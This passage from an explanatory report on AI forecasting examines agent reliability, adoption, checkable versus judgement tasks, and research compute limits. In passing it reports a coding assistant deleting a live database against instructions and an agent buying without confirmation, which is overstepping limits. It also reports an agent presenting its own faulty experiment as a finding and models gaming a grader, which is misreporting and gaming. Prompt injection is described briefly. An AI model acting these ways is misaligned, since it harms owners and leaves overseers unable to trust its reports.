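| Delay from 50% to 99% success, at 3.6 months per doubling | 22 months | 37 months | 24 months |

Hamilton could not establish which curve is right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models, and METR's curve fitted better for the other seven. METR would need at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at a failure rate of one in 10,000, and its suite had about 230. Ord therefore regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. A forecaster who thinks a milestone requires 99% success can estimate a delay of either two or three years from the same measurements, depending on the curve.

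### How agents perform at high success rates

METR publishes no 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Even at 80%, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was shorter than a constant hazard rate predicts. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's fitted value was little more than one hour.

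This is partly because the model sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell to nine hours. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore change the estimate for long ones. Other reasonable methods also raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

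The same note cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This complicates the demand for three to five nines of reliability, because human workers don't reach that level unaided either. A bank makes few serious payment errors because a second person checks large transfers and software rejects impossible ones. It could apply the same checks to an agent's work.

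Results from OpenAI's offices suggest that the gap is wider in real work. If the figures from Udinmwen and Naam are both right, agents there complete nearly half of their three-hour research tasks but fail a fifth of their 12-minute ones. The longer tasks are about 15 times as long as the shorter ones, whereas a constant hazard rate would give a ratio of about 3. An engineer who gives such an agent ambitious work therefore still has to check its small jobs.

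Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would lower the 80% horizon a great deal. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as assigned, an agent that succeeded on 94% of the rest would have an overall success rate of 80%. Redwood Research's post also estimated a much smaller gap than Naam's factor of 33, with horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. That was one researcher's estimate and mainly concerned 50% success, so it is weaker evidence about dependable work.

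### More accurate, but only slightly more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest measurements of agent reliability. It tests 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, who can change bookings and issue refunds. The paper uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

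They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were. They then scored consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well agents could predict their own success. They designed these scores so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them. For a task on which an agent has success rate p, for example:

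outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. An 80% success rate can be excellent or poor, depending on the use. If runs are independent, five attempts produce at least one success 99.97% of the time, which is enough for a programmer who can pick the best of five repairs. But all five succeed only 33% of the time, so an airline using the agent for five customers in the same situation would treat at least one of them wrongly about two times in three.

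Over 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. All the models remained inconsistent, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

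The results on confidence matter most for human review of agents' work. Newer agents' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they had become no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest had become worse. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong. By checking the 200 cases it was least confident about, staff could catch most of the errors if its confidence was a good guide to which cases were wrong, but only about 20 if it was no guide at all.

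The consistency score can fall even as an agent becomes more useful. It drops from 1 to 0 on a task that the agent used to fail every time and now completes half the time. Models pass through this stage as they learn new tasks, so learning itself could explain part of the slow progress in consistency. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a straight-line projection would take agents to perfect reliability in three years, but they reject it because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Equal difficulty at each step doesn't by itself make progress slow. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the hazard rate is constant, the failure rate on a short task of fixed length falls tenfold every year, which adds one nine of reliability a year. With κ at 0.6, each nine takes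 about 20 months. The main disagreement is about whether the general methods that lengthen horizons will also add nines, or whether developers will have to work on each kind of unreliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave this open.

### From faster coding to finished software

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). People still cite this result against claims about agents, but the developers used tools that are now more than a year and a half old.

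In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. These results match the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues cite.

METR has other reasons, besides who took part, for thinking this range too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Some ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that this trial design no longer measures the effect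 reliably. METR's November pilot avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task.

A developer who works faster doesn't necessarily deliver more software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the extra changes were no worse than the old ones.

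Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases. Developers may also have produced features nobody had asked for, since faster coding does not increase the number of users.

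According to Anthropic's figures, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. The estimate would be lower if agents write longer code for the same purpose, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

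### Review as the next queue

When agents write code faster, the work waits for the people who must approve it. Suppose the online shop's reviewers can check ten changes a day and its engineers submit five, at irregular times. In a standard queueing model, the average time from submission to approval, in days, is:

1 / (changes reviewed per day − changes submitted per day)

That is a fifth of a day with five submissions and a full day with nine. With ten, the backlog grows without limit. Before agents arrived, the reviewers had half their time to spare, but doubling the submissions is enough to make them a bottleneck. Agents that write code still faster would then not increase the number of finished changes.

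A firm can respond by reviewing less thoroughly, but it may not discover the resulting problems for months. At the firm studied by He and colleagues, the share of changes that were later reversed held steady. This suggests that its reviewers coped, though people only reverse changes when they have found a fault. A better response is to focus review time where a mistake would do the most harm. The shop might let agents correct its help pages without approval and have two engineers read every change to the payment code.

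Agents can also review each other's work. If one agent leaves a fault in 10% of its changes and a second catches 80% of those faults, only 2% of changes go out with a fault. But because errors cluster, two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same faults. If the reviewing agent catches only 30% of them, 7% of changes still go out faulty, and the shop will probably keep its human reviewers.

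### Permissions, security and liability

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Firms that read about such cases may restrict their own agents, even if those agents would almost never do the same.

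This caution can be rational. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payment cases a year and saves $5 on each, or $50,000 in total. If it gets 1% of cases wrong and each mistake costs $20, the firm loses $2,000. But if one case in 10,000 leads to a loss of $200,000, the expected annual loss is four times the savings. A trial of 500 cases would have about a 5% chance of including such a case. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide such rare disasters.

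Companies also have to answer for what their agents do. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that a company is liable for information its chatbot gives out. Outsiders may also try to exploit agents through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or an email so that the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so their results probably overstate how dependable agents would be with access to both customer data and the open web.

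The way agents behave gives firms another reason to restrict them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests from the failures and started monitoring entire runs. According to the company, the persistence that helps such models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to do something unwanted. Permission could therefore limit agents more as they improve, because an owner has more to fear from an agent that works for a week than from one that works for ten minutes.

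Ordinary engineering can reduce much of this risk. A firm can let an agent work on a copy of a database, cap its spending, and require approval only for actions that can't be undone. In the payment example, a rule that blocks any single loss above $1,000 would cut the expected damage of the rare failure from $200,000 to $1,000. The firm could then use the agent profitably without making it more reliable.

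### How far agents have spread

Survey figures from 2026 support the view that adoption is slow. Ellison's *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* takes the figures in its title from Cisco, the networking company. In Basu's *What Your AI Dashboard Won't Show You*, 79% of organisations report some adoption of agents, but only 11% run them in production, meaning in regular operations and not just in trials.

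The two writers disagree about the cause. Ellison blames reliability, while Basu, an executive at the software company Oracle, blames poor governance within firms. The difference matters for forecasts because better models would help with reliability but do little for governance. If a firm has not decided who may approve an agent's access to its accounts, a tenfold cut in the agent's failure rate will not shorten the delay.

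Both writers cite other people's surveys, which are only a rough guide. The surveys count a firm with one agent the same as a firm with a thousand, and an engineer who supervises a coding agent all day may not count as running one in production. They also show how many firms use agents, but not how fast that share is growing. A share that started at 5% would reach 80% in four years if it doubled every year, or in two years if it doubled every six months.

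Software shows how quickly people can adopt agents when they want to. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code alone made about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Many developers have also refused to work without AI, even for pay. Programmers can adopt agents quickly because they can start using one without reorganising the firm, and because tests and colleagues catch many of its mistakes. A hospital, by contrast, has to change its procedures before it can let an agent order medicines.

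### Why AI companies need not wait

The strongest objection to this view, at least for the milestones in most timeline forecasts, is that AI companies can use agents themselves before anyone else trusts them. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This measures how long agents worked rather than how much they achieved, but it shows that OpenAI had adopted them on a large scale.

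AI companies face fewer of these obstacles. They control their own computers, can change permissions in an afternoon, and have staff who know the models' weaknesses. Most importantly, a failed experiment usually just wastes some compute, whereas a failed refund loses another firm a customer. AI companies can therefore accept a 50% success rate on work that is easy to check and repeat, so an automated coder could arrive while 95% of firms still have no agents in production.

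But AI companies face these limits too. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and judge results, so work can also pile up there waiting for review. OpenAI also suspended a long-running model, which shows that an AI company may restrict its own agents. A mistake in a large training run can waste weeks of expensive compute, so that work is more like the payment system than the help page.

Adoption outside AI companies also matters because the companies need revenue, or investors who expect it, to keep buying chips. Suppose a company plans to quadruple its compute each year, but slow adoption leaves it only enough money to double it. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, as in the formula from Whitfill and colleagues, they will take twice as long to double. Slow adoption would then delay even the milestones that agents could reach entirely inside the laboratory.

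## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to judgement and learning on the job?

Giving AI agents every permission they need achieves little if they are good only at work that a program can score. Anyone forecasting a superhuman AI researcher has to decide how far skill at scored work carries over to the rest of a researcher's job.

A checkable task is one whose result somebody can score quickly, cheaply and reliably, such as fixing a function that has tests. A judgement task has no quick, clear score, such as deciding whether the online shop should replace its payment module. Most jobs involve both. The engineer who repairs the double charge writes code that tests can check, but also decides whether those tests cover the cases that matter.

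Some people think agents lack abilities that training on scored tasks doesn't teach, mainly good judgement without feedback and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience on the job). Others expect these abilities to improve along with general capability, or think long memory will make continual learning unnecessary. People in the first group add years to their forecasts for the period after agents master coding, while the others add months or nothing.

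### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that the lack of continual learning was a huge bottleneck. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help with essays, and rated the models about five out of ten. A new employee might start no better but would improve with months of correction, whereas the model starts every session from the same point. Patel compared writing better instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as people do.

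In December 2025 Patel cited the companies' own spending as further evidence that models would not soon learn on the job. The companies were paying for practice tasks that teach models to use particular programs, which he argued would be pointless if models were about to pick up such skills at work. He expected early forms of continual learning within a year or so, but thought human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years. The spending is weak evidence, because a company that expects human-level continual learning in three years can still profit until then from models that already know how to use a spreadsheet.

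Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents would need about a decade to work properly. He said that, among other gaps, they couldn't remember what people had told them earlier. He described reinforcement learning as sucking supervision through a straw, because the agent gets one score at the end of a long attempt and, if it succeeds, training reinforces every step, including the wrong turns.

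In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December. He said the agents still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. In March he released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. This was useful research, but it was also among the easiest kinds of research to check, because each change could be scored after five minutes of training.

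Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Patel in February 2026 that agents may not need to learn on the job, because broad training and a long context could be enough. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. If a new engineer reads and hears 50,000 words a day, an agent can take in three working weeks of that experience in minutes, but it has to rely on notes for anything that doesn't fit in the context. Notes work well for recording a rule that refunds above $500 need a second signature, but they are a poor way to pass on an engineer's sense of which alarms to ignore.

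Unlike the shop, AI companies have a partial substitute for learning on the job. They release new models every few months and can train each one on records of earlier models' work in their offices, so their agents can improve between versions even if no single version learns while in use. The lack of continual learning therefore probably delays wide use more than it delays an automated coder.

### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable work

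Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and it needs more of them if the scores are unreliable. Suppose half of an agent's attempts are good, and a grader correctly tells good from bad with probability q. Good attempts then score only 2q − 1 higher than bad ones on average, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. To get an equally clear signal, the developer must multiply the number of attempts by:

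1 / (2q − 1)²

This is 1.04 for a set of tests that is right 99% of the time, and 25 for experts who are right 60% of the time about whether a research plan is good. Each expert verdict may also take an afternoon.

Extra attempts help only if the grader's errors are random. If a grader consistently gives confident writing higher scores, training makes the agent write more confidently. Karpathy described a model that earned perfect scores from a grader model with solutions that ended in meaningless strings of letters.

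Skill should therefore depend on which tasks developers train on, as well as on whether a program could check them. Epoch AI's study of acceleration gives some evidence of this. Epoch AI found that progress had not sped up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, and suggests that this is because companies haven't focused recent reinforcement learning on this set-up. But it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

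OpenAI's results, as Udinmwen reports them, also show that how hard a task is for agents depends on more than whether a program can check the result. Agents did much worse on complex inference code, whose speed and output a program can measure, than on checking training runs, which takes some judgement about what a healthy run looks like.

### Horizons of years and horizons of hours

Ryan Greenblatt, in a post for Redwood Research, makes the strongest claim about how far AI performance on the two kinds of work has diverged. He looked at software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. In March 2026 he estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, given a good scaffold and a budget similar to a person's wages. This was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected about 4 times.

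His predicted time horizons for the end of 2026, years to decades at 50% success but only hours or days at 90%, can both be right. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length contain a difficulty that the agent's own tests never reveal, and the agent eventually finishes all the others. Its success rate is then 85% at every length, so its 50% horizon is unlimited, but it never reaches 90%. If such difficulties are rarer in short tasks, the agent may get above 90% on those lasting a few hours.

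Greenblatt says he had underestimated how much checkability matters, because it helps in two ways. Developers can train on checkable tasks, and the agent can also check its own work as it goes. Some tasks give only the first benefit, because the developer has an answer key that the agent can't see. Greenblatt thinks agents are far worse at these than at tasks they can check themselves, and that they do only somewhat worse than that on tasks nobody can check easily. If he is right, much of agents' success on large projects comes from feedback during the work, and better training scores alone won't produce the same success on tasks without that feedback.

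Greenblatt estimates that horizons on typical internal tasks are two or three times shorter than on METR's. Combined with the factor of 20, this makes horizons on easily checked tasks 40 to 60 times longer than on typical internal tasks, a gap of between five and six doublings. If the gap stayed constant, typical internal tasks would reach the same horizon 19 to 21 months later at the recent doubling time. But Greenblatt believes progress on the easily checked tasks is already faster than exponential, in which case the gap is growing.

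Most AI research falls outside this class of easily checked tasks. Agents can build an internal tool, or implement a precisely specified model design and compare its output with that of a slower version known to be correct. But testing a change to a full-scale training run takes an expensive run, and other experiments need taste to come up with the idea or interpret the result. Greenblatt therefore expected excellent performance on the checkable part to speed up research only moderately before something else held it back.

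Agents can struggle when a task needs new ideas, even if its results are easy to check. Greenblatt also asked agents to improve something already well optimised, an AI research task whose results could be checked easily and with few resources. They used the same scaffold that had produced months' worth of work on large software projects, but made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They mostly made small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each.

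Greenblatt thinks taste is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skill. He suggests this may be because taste comes either from training in the relevant field or from pretraining, which improves perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall. He still roughly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. One reason is that much current progress comes from fairly unimaginative research, so agents that are very fast engineers with mediocre taste would help a great deal.

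### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update included judgement tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. A good evaluation measures something worth knowing and is hard to cheat on. No program can score these qualities, and testing a proposed evaluation by running it could take weeks.

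METR called the designs "borderline-useful", but Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's employees found none of them useful. Both can be right if the raters used a grade between useless and useful. For example, a design with a promising idea but a broken scoring rule might give a researcher something to work with, even though it isn't fit to run. On this reading, Opus 5.5's borderline rating means that agents' designs have improved in a year from ones staff would discard to ones they might be able to fix.

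A simple count of useful designs would not show that progress. If 14% of the model's designs were truly useful, staff who rated 20 of them would still have a 5% chance of finding none useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. People have already rated the arguments, so testing a model's judgement on them takes little work. But the score only measures agreement with those people, so a model would lose points for noticing a flaw they had all missed. Developers could also train on such ratings, which would turn this judgement task into a checkable one, though this would take many hours of expert time.

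### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

METR's tests of Anthropic's Mythos models found similar unevenness within research. According to a web summary titled *METR*, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights for an unpublished machine-learning problem, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, test and implement the insights. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions.

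In June 2026 METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

METR (2026) then assessed a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and published its summary in November. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. Much of the evidence came from Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The rest came mainly from Anthropic, through a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could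 fully automate AI research.

METR could therefore establish a gain only on timed, scored work. It had little evidence on whether the model's judgement had improved as much. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary. METR wrote the summary before October, when it assessed the company from inside and had much more internal information.

Anthropic has said that the previous release, Fable 5.1, was well below its human researchers and engineers. The company gave this as a reason for rating the risk from automated AI research as low, so it had some incentive to understate the model's abilities. It also reported that METR's external tests were consistent with its assessment.

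### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by hand, using the same list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be willing to hand the task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average of 65%. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

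GPT-6 Astra made a more revealing mistake in a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code had run and nothing in the output marked the result as wrong, so to catch the mistake, a researcher would have to be suspicious of so many empty runs.

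Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. Models with similar scores on the index can evidently differ greatly in how much of a real job they can do.

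Even Fable 5.2's 82% leaves a lot of work for people. If a task had 20 requirements and the model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 2% of the time. At 97%, it would meet them all about half the time. Requirements aren't independent in practice, but the example shows that scores can rise for a long time before anyone can hand over a task, and that many tasks might then follow quickly. Epoch AI has already partly automated one task, making basic charts, and removed it from the test. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

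On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias also matters for training because developers hope to use models as graders where no test exists. A grader that prefers a model's chart to a better human one would train the next model to make similar charts.

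These results partly support both sides. Agents were weakest where the doubters would expect, but if the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points on hand-graded work in a single release, while OpenAI's gained nothing.

### Research taste and mathematics

Mathematical research seems to require taste, so AI's recent successes there are some of the best evidence that training on checkable problems carries over to judgement. OpenAI's *Milestone* page includes a result from May 2026 on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had conjectured 80 years earlier that the largest possible number rises only very slightly faster than n as n grows. An OpenAI model disproved this by showing that the number can rise faster.

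Mathematicians can check such a result line by line once they have the proof, and a computer checked the solution that OpenAI's agents found to the Navier–Stokes problem. In both cases, the search was much harder to check than the finished work, because a partial proof has no score. Agents had to decide which approaches deserved more effort, which is a form of judgement.

However, this may have been a limited kind of judgement. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes at a large enough scale to pursue many bad ideas and discard them at the final check. An AI company can't do this when every idea needs a large training run. People had also chosen both problems and stated exactly what would count as an answer, whereas an AI researcher often has to start by working out which question is worth asking.

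The table compares these results with the other research tasks.

| Task | Who set the question | Feedback during the work | How people judged the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | Mathematicians | Little before a full proof | Checking the proof | Solved |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Karpathy | A score every five minutes | The same score | 11% less training time |
| Unpublished machine-learning problem | METR | Experiments | Comparison with known insights | Four of five found |
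| New evaluations of AI systems | Partly the model | Little or none | Ratings by METR's staff | Borderline at best |
| Epoch AI's research tasks | Partly the model | Some, but easy to misread | Grading by hand | Below employee standard |

Agents did best when someone else had set the question and the result could be checked. The unit distance problem suggests that they can succeed without frequent feedback if there is a reliable check at the end. But the five cases also differ in subject, model and effort, so they can't show how much each of these conditions mattered.

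Everyday use shows a similar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor who studies entrepreneurship, describes a website that Claude Fable 5.2 built about a famously difficult literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thought the site would have taken people months to build, and he found no major factual errors in it. But the first version, though accurate, was dull, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own vague instructions.

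Anthropic's published benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether success on checkable tasks carries over to judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the cheaper Opus 5.5 kept a small lead over Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge rates the finished work, which suggests that the extra capability had gone mostly into objectively scored tasks. But Fable 5.2 improved greatly on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects whose results people also judge. Mollick asked the model to find an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research and study it, and Mowshowitz called the outcome interesting and useful. This is an encouraging sign of the model's ability to choose research questions, but it is only one case.

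### Matched tasks

Existing comparisons change too many things at once. When agents do worse at designing evaluations than at repairing code, the cause could be the lack of feedback, the subject, a shortage of training examples or stricter graders. RE-Bench's one task with a hidden score has the same problem because its content also differs from that of the other tasks.

A better experiment would vary only how quickly agents can check their results. Researchers could give agents the same engineering and research problems, with some agents getting a score whenever they ask, others once a day, and the rest only at the end. The same hidden grader would mark all the final work. Skilled people would do the tasks under the same conditions, since they also do worse without feedback. The tasks would have to stay secret, because developers can train on any task that a program can grade.

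The trend across several generations of models would matter more than the first result. Suppose agents start with a 40-hour horizon when they get instant scores and a 2.5-hour horizon when they don't, a gap of four doublings. A year later, at the recent rate, the horizon with scores is about 400 hours. If the horizon without scores has grown to 25 hours, the gap is unchanged and skill is carrying over with a lag of about 14 months, which forecasters can add to their dates. If it has reached only 5 hours, the gap has widened to more than six doublings, and a trend measured on checkable tasks is a poor guide to when agents will be able to choose research directions. If it has reached 100 hours, the gap has narrowed to two doublings and judgement is catching up.

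This design would measure the effect of feedback during the work. To measure the effect of training, a developer would need to train two copies of a model, one with scored practice in a field and one without, and compare them on that field's judgement tasks. Only AI companies can afford to do this with leading models.

Learning on the job needs a separate test. Agents and newly hired engineers could do the same 30 tasks in an unfamiliar codebase, with some agents keeping notes from one task to the next and others starting afresh each time. If the engineers are twice as fast by the end and the agents with notes have improved as much, notes are an adequate substitute for learning over that period. A job lasts much longer than 30 tasks, so the test would have to continue until one group stopped improving.

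## Can AI-run research make up for limited compute?

Even if an AI chose research directions as skillfully as a company's best scientists, it would still need chips to test its ideas. Forecasters who expect very fast progress think agents would discover ways to get more out of those chips. If agents find a training method that needs half as much compute, the company can do twice as much with the chips it has. Agents could also ease several other bottlenecks by writing practice tasks, closing loopholes in graders and making finished models cheaper to run.

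Sceptics reply that an idea about training has to be tested in a training run. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and cleverer researchers can't make it finish sooner. In their view, research speeds up until every chip is busy with a well-prepared experiment, and after that it is limited by how fast the company adds chips.

### The stages of the AI Futures Model

Lifland and colleagues built the optimistic argument into the AI Futures Model, the simulation behind their 2026 forecasts. The simulation calculates how many experiments a company can run with its coding labour and chips, then multiplies the result by research taste, the skill of choosing informative experiments. This research makes algorithms more efficient, though each gain takes more effort than the last. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which in turn makes agents better at both coding and choosing experiments.

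In the first stage, agents take over more of the coding until the company has an automated coder, while people still choose the experiments. Engineers' time becomes plentiful, so more experiments wait for chips.

In the second stage, agents acquire research taste until they reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher. Better taste directly eases the shortage of chips. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a year, and ten of them lead to an improvement. If agents choose experiments well enough that 20 do, progress doubles with the same number of chips.

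In the third stage, each generation of agents builds a better one. Progress accelerates only if the agents improve faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Models with this general structure can give quite late dates. According to METR's *Notes*, in February 2026 Kwa built a version with only eight parameters that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

### Amdahl's law

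The title of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* names the classic objection. Its author considers *AI 2027* the best-researched case for short timelines but expects AI to take substantially longer. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying point in the 1960s about machines with many processors. If part of a job takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

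Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 4 hours and the project takes 64, which makes the project 1.56 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so the project could be at most 1.67 times faster.

In the later stages of the AI Futures Model, AI speeds up more of the job, which raises this limit. Suppose that 30 of the other 60 hours go to choosing and interpreting experiments and 30 to waiting for them to run.

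| What improves | Hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 10 times faster | 64 | 1.56 |
| Coding and choosing, 10 times faster | 37 | 2.7 |
| Coding and choosing, instant | 30 | 3.3 |
| Both 10 times faster, and experiments take half as long | 22 | 4.5 |

If agents do everything in this project except wait for experiments to run, they make it at most 3.3 times faster. To speed it up more, they must find experiments that give the same answer in less time.

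Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but faster coding changes what they attempt. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. The economic models behind Kwa's estimate of research output allow for this kind of change. In the simplest such model, if coding has a weight of 40% and people write eight times as much code, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3. Amdahl's law would give 1.54 for coding that is eight times faster.

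The extra experiments need chips, however. If a team goes from testing two ideas a week to testing ten, its bottleneck moves from programming to compute, unless the new experiments are much smaller.

### Trading labour for chips

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity formula. For research labour L and experiment compute C, both measured relative to today, it is:

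research output = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. When σ is very high, either input can stand in for the other. The table shows how output changes with equal weights if compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | With 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
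|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with α in place of p. Output can then never double, however many agents the company runs. Raising the weight on labour to 80% at the same elasticity allows output to rise almost fivefold before the shortage of chips stops it.

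The elasticity also helps determine whether the third stage can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose agents take 12 months to double the efficiency of their algorithms, and the next doubling needs twice as much research because the easy ideas have been used up. If the first doubling gives the company nine times as much research labour, then at an elasticity of 1, with equal weights on labour and compute, its research output triples and the next doubling takes eight months. If labour grows only 2.25-fold, output rises by half and the next doubling takes 16 months. Labour must grow more than fourfold for the next doubling to be faster than the first. At an elasticity of 0.5, the next doubling takes longer than 12 months however much labour grows.

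### Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates

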